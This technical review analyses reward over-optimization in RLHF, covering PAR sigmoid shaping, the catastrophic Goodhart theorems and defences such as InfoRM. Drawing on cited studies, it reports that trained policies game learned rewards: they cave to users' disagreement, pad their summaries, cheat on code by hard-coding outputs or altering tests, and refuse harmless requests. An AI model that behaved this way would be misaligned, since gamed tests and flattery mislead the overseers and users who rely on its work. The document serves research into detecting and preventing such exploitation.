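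In a longer test, the researchers trained models with the three best methods for two epochs. Minmax and weight averaging deteriorated, while PAR kept a high win rate. The researchers still expect over-optimization if training goes on long enough.

The baseline is rather weak because the main comparison used a KL weight of 0.005. In a separate test with raw scores, raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate. A comparison against a raw-score policy with a well-chosen KL weight would better show how much the sigmoid adds.

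The log-sigmoid's poor result also needs context, because Wang and colleagues had found that it worked well. The log-sigmoid is centred on the 85th percentile, while PAR is centred on a typical SFT response. If the 85th percentile is 2 points above a typical SFT response, a policy at that level gains 0.5 per extra point with the log-sigmoid but only 0.105 with PAR. At the same KL weight, the log-sigmoid therefore gives the policy almost five times as much incentive to raise its score. Wang and colleagues tried a range of KL weights, so their comparison depended less on one setting.

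### Bounded rewards that still failed

Clip limits every reward to a range, yet it failed completely, probably because the range moves with the policy's average score. If the standard deviation is 1, the ceiling is 2 when the average is 1 and 6 when the average reaches 5. The policy can always gain by scoring a little above its recent average.

Minmax keeps rewards between 0 and 1, but it never saturates. If scores have ranged from −5 to 7, each extra point adds 1/12 to the reward, however high the score already is. This scaling has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying the KL weight by 12, from 0.005 to 0.06, which may be why Minmax worked for one epoch but not for two.

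Fu and colleagues also tried a steeper sigmoid shifted to the right, σ(3(r − r_ref − 3)). Although this reward also stays between 0 and 1, the policy learned slowly at first and over-optimized later. The incentive to raise the score is strongest at a margin of 3, where this function's slope is 0.75 and PAR's is 0.045. A bounded reward still has to flatten before the reward model becomes unreliable.

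PAR only partly meets that condition. Fu and colleagues compared the reward model's predicted preferences with DeepSeek-V3's judgments. The two agreed well up to a predicted preference of about 0.8, but above that the actual win rate was lower than predicted. A prediction of 0.8 corresponds to a margin of 1.39, where PAR's slope is still 64% of its maximum, so PAR keeps rewarding higher scores well after they stop being reliable. In their main runs, though, PAR's proxy reward stayed below about 6, the level at which several other methods began to over-optimize.

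### Stability and the limits of the theory

Fu and colleagues suspect that large rewards cause harm partly through PPO's critic, a second network that predicts how much reward a response will receive. PPO makes a response more likely when its reward exceeds the prediction, so inaccurate predictions lead to bad updates. The critic's error was smaller and steadier with PAR than with raw scores.

The PAR paper offers two theorems in support of its method. The first limits the variance of the total reward to 1/(1 − γ)², but the experiments set the discount γ to 1, which makes this limit infinite. The PAR reward still contributes a variance of at most 0.25, because it lies between 0 and 1 and PPO gives it only at the last token. The KL terms add some variance to the total.

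The second theorem shows that the sigmoid gives the least noisy policy updates among all rewards with the same average for each response. One such reward is a random one that equals 1 with probability σ(r − r_ref) and 0 otherwise. Replacing a random reward with its average always reduces noise, so the same proof would work for any other function in place of the sigmoid. The theorem doesn't compare the sigmoid with clipping, tanh or the raw score. Neither theorem deals with the reward model's errors, so a policy can still learn steadily to exploit a wrong score.

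### Best-of-n picks the same response

The sigmoid is strictly increasing, so a response with a higher raw score also has a higher PAR reward, even when PAR averages over several references. In the example with three responses, best-of-3 picks the overrated one whether it uses the raw score, PAR or the log-sigmoid. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that best-of-n results depend only on how the proxy ranks the candidates. The same holds for the method in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024), which trains a policy to imitate best-of-n sampling.

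Transforming rewards can change which response is chosen when a developer adds several rewards together. Suppose one response beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another beats it with probability 0.99 on helpfulness and 0.45 on harmlessness. The sums of their raw margins are equal, but the sums of their log-sigmoids are −0.21 and −0.81, so the more balanced first response wins. Wang and colleagues found that summing log-sigmoids worked better than a weighted sum of raw scores in best-of-n sampling with up to 191 candidates.

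The size of the gaps does affect reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but how much PAR helps depends on the penalty's weight, λ. Suppose the good and the overrated response are equally likely under the SFT model. PAR leaves a gap of 0.119 between them, so at λ = 0.1 the best policy produces the overrated one about 3.3 times as often. With raw margins and the same λ, the ratio would be e⁸⁰. But at λ = 0.005, the weight Fu and colleagues used, the ratio under PAR is more than 20 billion. With no KL penalty, the best policy always produces the top-scoring response, whichever increasing function the developer applies to the score.

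So PAR's good results at such a low weight can't be due to the ceiling making the best possible policy safe. More likely, the shrinking incentive slowed training enough that it didn't reach that policy within two epochs. The guarantee in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* is similarly conditional, since a small cap keeps the output close to the base model only if the reward isn't weighted too heavily.

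### Saturation also hides real improvements

The sigmoid compresses all high scores, whether the reward model has overrated a response or people really would prefer it. If an excellent answer has a margin of 8 and a good one has a margin of 6, their PAR rewards differ by only 0.002. This matters most when the policy is much better than the SFT model, because nearly every response then gets a reward close to 1.

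If the developer raised the reference by replacing the SFT responses with responses from the improved policy, margins would start near zero again and the signal would return. So would the incentive to exploit the reward model, in a range of scores where the model has already proved less reliable. Wang and colleagues describe the choice of reference as a trade-off of this kind. A reference that is too low stops learning early, and one that is too high leaves the reward almost linear.

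### Normalization can undo the ceiling

Many training methods rescale rewards before using them. GRPO, for example, subtracts the mean reward of a group of responses to the same prompt and divides by the group's standard deviation. Fu and colleagues point out that minmax and mean-std scaling then have no effect, because this normalization cancels any linear rescaling. PAR is nonlinear, so it still has some effect, but it no longer keeps the differences between rewards small.

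Take five responses that are all deep in the flat part of the sigmoid:

| Margin | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAR reward | 0.9975 | 0.9991 | 0.9997 | 0.9999 | 0.99995 |
| PAR after normalization | −1.88 | −0.15 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Raw margin after normalization | −1.41 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 |

The PAR rewards differ by at most 0.0024, but after normalization they still produce a full-sized update. The sigmoid does narrow the normalized gap between the responses with margins of 8 and 10, from 1.41 to 0.32. This benefit disappears when the group has only two responses, because the higher one gets +1 and the lower one −1 with or without the sigmoid.

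Fu and colleagues' PPO code also normalizes, but only after subtracting the KL penalty from the reward, so both are scaled by the same factor. Their GRPO code leaves the KL penalty out of the normalization, so dividing by a tiny standard deviation makes the reward much stronger relative to the penalty.

On Gemma2-2B, GRPO showed no over-optimization even with raw scores, and PAR performed only slightly better than raw scores. This makes it hard to tell whether normalization weakened PAR.

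Work on other rewards suggests that the problem is real. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studied groups of attempts by language-model agents in which every attempt had failed, so the rewards within a group differed only by a small added reward. Normalization amplified that difference to full size. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) removed the division by the standard deviation while training on a Bradley-Terry reward model, and both the quality and the variety of the responses improved. The paper recommends dividing only when the reward is reliable, and a saturated score from an imperfect reward model is not reliable.

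## What happens under stronger optimization

The same reward model can look safe under mild optimization and fail under stronger optimization. Xu and colleagues optimized against one ordinary reward model for Reddit summaries in two ways. With best-of-n sampling, the win rate against human-written summaries rose from 28.4% at n = 16 to 34.2% at n = 128, so this test showed no over-optimization. At n = 128, best-of-n sampling is at most 3.9 nats from the policy that wrote the samples. The collapsed PPO policy, trained without a KL penalty, was 193 nats away and won only 7.2%.

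What happens beyond the distance tested depends partly on how often the reward model makes extreme errors.

### Heavy and light tails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the reward model's error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

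Their results depend on the tail of a distribution, the probability P(X > x) of exceeding a large value x. A distribution is heavy-tailed if

e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. The normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. Under a heavy-tailed power law such as P(X > x) = 1/x³, values above 200 are only 8 times rarer than values above 100.

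By the main theorem, if the proxy rewards of SFT responses are heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for any target reward and any KL limit, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit.

The proof builds such a policy. Choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of all responses scoring above t to c/t. Each of them scores more than t, so together they add at least c to the average reward. The KL divergence is approximately

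(c/t) · log[(c/t) / P(U > t)]

The table shows the KL divergence in nats for a gain of about 10 points (c = 10), if the average reward starts at zero.

| Threshold t | New share of responses above t | KL, power-law tail 1/t³ | KL, exponential tail e^(−t) | KL, normal tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 | 50,000 |
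| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 | 500,000 |

With a power-law tail, the share c/t shrinks much faster than the logarithm grows as the threshold t rises, so the KL divergence goes to zero. With an exponential tail the two effects cancel, so the divergence stays roughly constant, and with a normal tail it grows.

A second theorem shows that when rewards are light-tailed, limiting the KL divergence also limits the average reward for any policy, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the KL divergence does. If rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 1, a policy with a KL divergence of d nats can gain at most √(2d), which is 0.07 at 0.0024 nats.

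Together, the two theorems imply what Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. If true value is light-tailed but errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the SFT model can have an enormous proxy reward, but its true value must stay close to the SFT model's. This holds even if the errors depend on quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum version of the work, adds that if true value is also heavy-tailed, it isn't guaranteed to stay close, and its average could even fall without limit.

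To apply the result to language models, Kwa and colleagues assume that each new token is appended to the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text. They can then give every response with a reward above the threshold the same proportional increase in probability, so the KL divergence between the new policy and the original equals the KL divergence between their reward distributions.

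The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them. In the power-law row for t = 1,000, the SFT model writes a response above the threshold once in a billion attempts, so PPO would probably never sample one. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence are more likely to both become large. They are more concerned about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target, as some RLHF code does. To make its rare hacks more extreme without exceeding the target, a policy must either hack less often or write worse ordinary answers. Once the average reward is large, hacking less often loses more reward than writing worse ordinary answers, so the ordinary answers get worse.

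### Light tails are not enough

Light-tailed errors do much less harm when they are independent of true value. Let the proxy reward U be the sum of true value V and error X. The best policy under a KL penalty of weight λ multiplies the probability of each response by exp(U/λ), which equals exp(V/λ) times exp(X/λ). When V and X are independent, each factor changes the distribution of only its own variable. If V is normal with a variance of 1 and X is normal with a variance of 3, the average true value rises to 1/λ and the average error to 3/λ. Three-quarters of the KL divergence comes from selecting for error, but true value still grows without limit as λ shrinks.

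Kwa and colleagues prove this more generally for light-tailed errors and unbounded true value. Strictly, the result also requires the average of exp(U/λ) to be finite, which it is not at small λ if the tail is only exponential.

They find the same split when a policy keeps only responses with a proxy reward above some cut-off, which resembles best-of-n sampling with a large n. Suppose the probability of an error above x is 1/x³ and true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. An error above 100 then has a probability of one in a million, while a true value above 10 has a probability of about 10⁻²³. Nearly every response that scores above 100 therefore does so because of error alone, and the average true value returns to its level before selection. If the errors are instead lighter-tailed than any exponential, the average true value grows without limit as the cut-off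 rises.

The weak assumption is that errors are independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors average zero at every level of true value, but occur only on responses with a true value between −1 and 1, where they are normal with a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores then come almost entirely from these mediocre responses, so true value stops improving. Their footnote gives its limit as 0, but the arithmetic gives 1, because the mediocre responses with a true value near 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score.

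This example produces the full rise and fall if the errors occur only on responses with a true value between −2 and −1.

| Proxy reward cut-off | Average true value of responses above it |
|---|---|
| No cut-off | 0 |
| 1 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 0.53 |
| 4 | −0.97 |

All the errors are light-tailed, but strong selection still leaves responses worse than the SFT average. A KL penalty would not solve this, because the responses with the highest proxy rewards are bad.

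Kwa and colleagues suspect that such a dependence between a response's error and its quality explains why gold scores fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The features that give a response an unusually high error may also make it worse. They also mention other possible explanations, including that OpenAI's reward models had heavier-tailed errors than open models.

### The tails of two reward models

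To measure reward tails in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia reward model and Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. They scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens and 16,000 shorter responses written by a Llama chat model.

Starling's scores for the Llama responses were roughly normal, as were Pythia's for the random strings. Starling's scores for the random strings were ambiguous, because one outlier suggested a heavy tail but a statistical test was consistent with a light one. The Llama responses matter more because developers don't start RLHF from a policy that writes random tokens.

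They also searched directly for token strings that Starling overrates, using a gradient-based method developed for attacks on chatbots. After 1,000 iterations, the best string scored 2.24, while the Llama model's responses averaged 0.33. Llama would almost never write that string, which has a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats and gain only 0.019 in average reward (the paper gives 0.026). Keeping only the top one in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary responses would produce the same KL divergence and a much larger gain.

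These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed but don't prove it. A sample of 16,000 reveals little about responses rarer than one in 16,000, which corresponds to about 10 nats. Xu and colleagues' unpenalized policy moved 193 nats. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings. Any reward model that accepts a limited number of tokens has a maximum score, so the practical question is whether its scores look heavy-tailed over the range that a policy can reach.

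### What this implies for each defence

The theorems and the published formulas allow some deductions about the defences, though none of these deductions has the weight of an experiment.

**InfoRM.** *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* uses a network g to turn the code into a score, as in the original version. If the codes of SFT responses followed the Gaussian prior exactly, which training encourages but doesn't ensure, the tail of the score would depend on g. An exponential g would make the scores log-normal, which is heavy-tailed. If g consists of linear layers and ReLUs, the scores are light-tailed because its output grows at most linearly with the size of the code.

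In the second case, a standard inequality for Gaussian distributions limits the gain at a KL divergence of d to L√(2d), where L is the steepest slope of g. With L = 1, the limit is 0.07 at 0.0024 nats and 10 at 50 nats. Under these assumptions, InfoRM prevents a huge reward at negligible KL divergence, but the score can keep rising as the divergence grows. The limit applies only to the proxy reward, so true value can fall if the errors depend on quality.

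BNRM's encoder sets the shape k and the scale of a Weibull distribution for each response. The distribution's tail is exp(−(x/scale)^k), which is light when k is at least 1 and heavy when k is below 1. With a scale of 1, the probability that an activation exceeds 5 is about 10⁻¹¹ at k = 2 but 11% at k = 0.5. Light-tailed noise is more likely because the preference loss favours large k.

Multiplying a random activation by a random weight makes the tail heavier. If both have k = 2, their product has a roughly exponential tail, and if both have k = 1, the tail is heavy. Using average weights at scoring time would remove this effect.

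The scale matters more than the noise because optimization can push the policy toward text that makes the encoder output a large scale, but it can't control the random draw. At k = 2, raising the scale from 1 to 5 raises the probability of an activation above 5 from about 10⁻¹¹ to 37%. If the scales across SFT responses have a heavy tail, the rewards do too, even when the noise is light-tailed. Non-negativity doesn't help because it removes the lower tail, and the theorem concerns the upper tail.

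DIR leaves the score unbounded, so it does not protect against heavy-tailed errors. If it removes the connection between length and error, it reduces one kind of dependence that makes light-tailed errors harmful, but errors connected to other features remain.

PAR's reward lies between 0 and 1, so it can't be heavy-tailed. At a KL divergence of d, its average can rise by at most √(d/2), or 0.035 at 0.0024 nats. This bound requires applying the sigmoid to each response's score before averaging, as PAR does. Kwa and colleagues warn against applying the sigmoid to the policy's average score instead. One response in 1,000 with a score of 10,000 would then raise the average score by 10 and bring the reward close to 1. Under PAR, the same response adds at most 0.001 to the average reward.

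The sigmoid does not correct the reward model's ranking errors. Suppose one in 1,000 of the SFT model's responses is worthless but has a PAR reward of almost 1, while the average reward is 0.5. A policy that always wrote such responses would raise the average reward by about 0.5, with a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the SFT model. It would score higher than the SFT model on the KL-penalized objective at any KL weight below about 0.07. Fu and colleagues used a weight of 0.005.

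Bounding a reward can also introduce an error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares, where profits really are heavy-tailed. With a bounded reward, the agent would have no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

### InfoRM's failure in mathematics

Researchers who propose new defences often use InfoRM as a baseline. They have less reason than its inventors to find its best settings, but their tests cover tasks that the original papers did not.

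The most damaging result comes from *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, which tested InfoRM on mathematics. The policy and the reward models started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the reward models learned from pairs of worked solutions. PPO then trained the policy to maximize the learned reward, and the gold score was the share of correct final answers. The table shows averages over three runs. The familiar problems came from GSM8K and MATH, the sources of the training data, and the unfamiliar ones came from five other datasets.

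| | Reward model accuracy, familiar | Reward model accuracy, unfamiliar | Correct answers after PPO, familiar | Correct answers after PPO, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no PPO | – | – | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Standard reward model | 67.9% | 83.0% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 82.5% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM, the paper's method | 70.1% | 85.6% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

InfoRM ranked pairs of solutions almost as well as the standard reward model, but the policy trained with it scored 19 points lower than the SFT model on familiar problems and 30 points lower on unfamiliar ones. InfoRM's predicted reward and the gold score diverged sharply during training. The standard deviations were at most 1.6 points, so chance doesn't explain the lower scores.

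It isn't clear that the bottleneck caused InfoRM's poor result. CausalRM also applies a KL penalty to the part of its latent representation that determines the reward, and it produced the best policy. Unlike InfoRM, it has a second set of components for information unrelated to preferences, and it must reconstruct the language model's original vector from both sets. InfoRM's result may also have depended on β, since Miao and colleagues found that settings could change results a great deal. Even so, a defence that can make a policy much worse than no reinforcement learning needs a reliable way to choose its settings.

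InfoRM did better in the same paper's dialogue tests. CausalRM's policy beat the standard one by 54.8% to 12.1% on familiar prompts, but beat InfoRM's by only 45.5% to 16.9%. On unfamiliar prompts, CausalRM's policy led the standard one by 35 points and InfoRM's by 19. This indirect comparison suggests that InfoRM still improved on the standard reward model in chat.

### Flattery, code and refusals

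*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested InfoRM on three kinds of exploitation. It measured how often a policy gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed, how long its summaries became, and how often it cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding expected outputs or altering the tests. GPT-4 identified the cheating.

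Their own method trains a "hacker" policy to find responses that a fixed reward model overrates, along with a detector for such responses. One of their baselines adds the hacker's responses to the training data of an ordinary reward model. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Measure | SFT | PPO | PPO with KL penalty | ODIN | InfoRM | Retrained on hacker's responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
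| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 48.4% | 43.7% | 43.1% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 | 67.2 | 65.2 | 70.4 |
| Summary length, tokens | 142 | 341 | 261 | 192 | 206 | 184 |
| Cheating on code | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 38.2% | 36.1% | 32.3% |
| Solutions passing held-out tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 34.8% | 36.4% | 36.0% | 36.8% |

InfoRM reduced all three kinds of exploitation compared with plain PPO, and reduced sycophancy and cheating more than the KL penalty did. ODIN, which targets length directly, gave shorter summaries. InfoRM's policy still cheated on more than a third of the programming tasks, about nine times as often as the SFT model, and scored 14 points lower on helpfulness than plain PPO. The pattern was similar with Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

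An ordinary reward model retrained on the hacker's responses did slightly better than InfoRM in every row. This suggests that examples of successful exploits can help at least as much as a bottleneck, though finding them takes extra training. InfoRM's results come from ordinary RLHF, so they don't show how well it would withstand a hacker trained to attack it.

*IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a second paper with the same lead author, measured needless refusals, which Miao and colleagues had illustrated only with examples. A policy trained with ordinary PPO refused 23.4% of harmless requests, compared with 18.2% with a KL penalty and 14.5% with InfoRM. The InfoRM policy also refused slightly more harmful requests than the ordinary policy (90.5% against 89.8%), so it had not simply become more permissive.

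In the same paper's simulation with a known gold reward, InfoRM raised the gold score from 3.52 to 3.95 and reduced the gap between proxy and gold from 1.86 to 1.08. A KL penalty gave a gold score of 3.78 and a gap of 1.42. The paper's own method, which finds and penalizes the features behind known exploits, gave a gold score of 4.38 and a gap of 0.41. Unlike InfoRM, it needs a small set of labelled exploits to start from.

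All three papers test InfoRM, so their results do not carry over to BNRM or DIR.

### Longer runs and other kinds of task

A test can miss over-optimization if it stops training too early. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy on Anthropic's prompts and compared its answers with GPT-4o's. With a standard reward model, the win rate rose from 14.6% to 49.1% at step 640 and then declined, so a test that ended at step 600 would have shown only improvement. With ensembles of five reward models, win rates peaked at step 896, at between 47.0% and 50.3%. The ensembles therefore delayed the decline but did not produce a much better policy.

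Sun and colleagues' reward model outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each response. The method measures uncertainty by how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses, and subtracts a multiple of this uncertainty from the reward. The resulting policy peaked later, at step 960, and higher, at 54.7%. Replacing the penalty with random draws from the reward distribution worked less well. This is some evidence that randomness in a reward, which BNRM also has, protects less than an explicit penalty for uncertainty. With a penalty multiplier of zero, the method behaved much like the standard reward model, and at 50, five times the chosen value, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

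The InfoRM tests on mathematics, sycophancy, length and code used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each, the policy wrote a response and received a learned score for it. But when an agent uses tools, what it reads next depends on search results or program output as well as its own text. This violates the assumption, in the language-model version of the catastrophic Goodhart theorem, that the policy's own tokens determine the next state. The general result about heavy-tailed distributions still holds, but the KL divergence between policies may no longer match the KL divergence between their reward distributions.

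Automatic checks can give rewards that are bounded and non-negative without a sigmoid, such as 1 for a program that passes its tests and 0 for one that fails. These rewards cannot have heavy tails, and there is no learned score for a bottleneck to compress. But a program that hard-codes the outputs expected by the visible tests still earns 1, the same as a correct solution.
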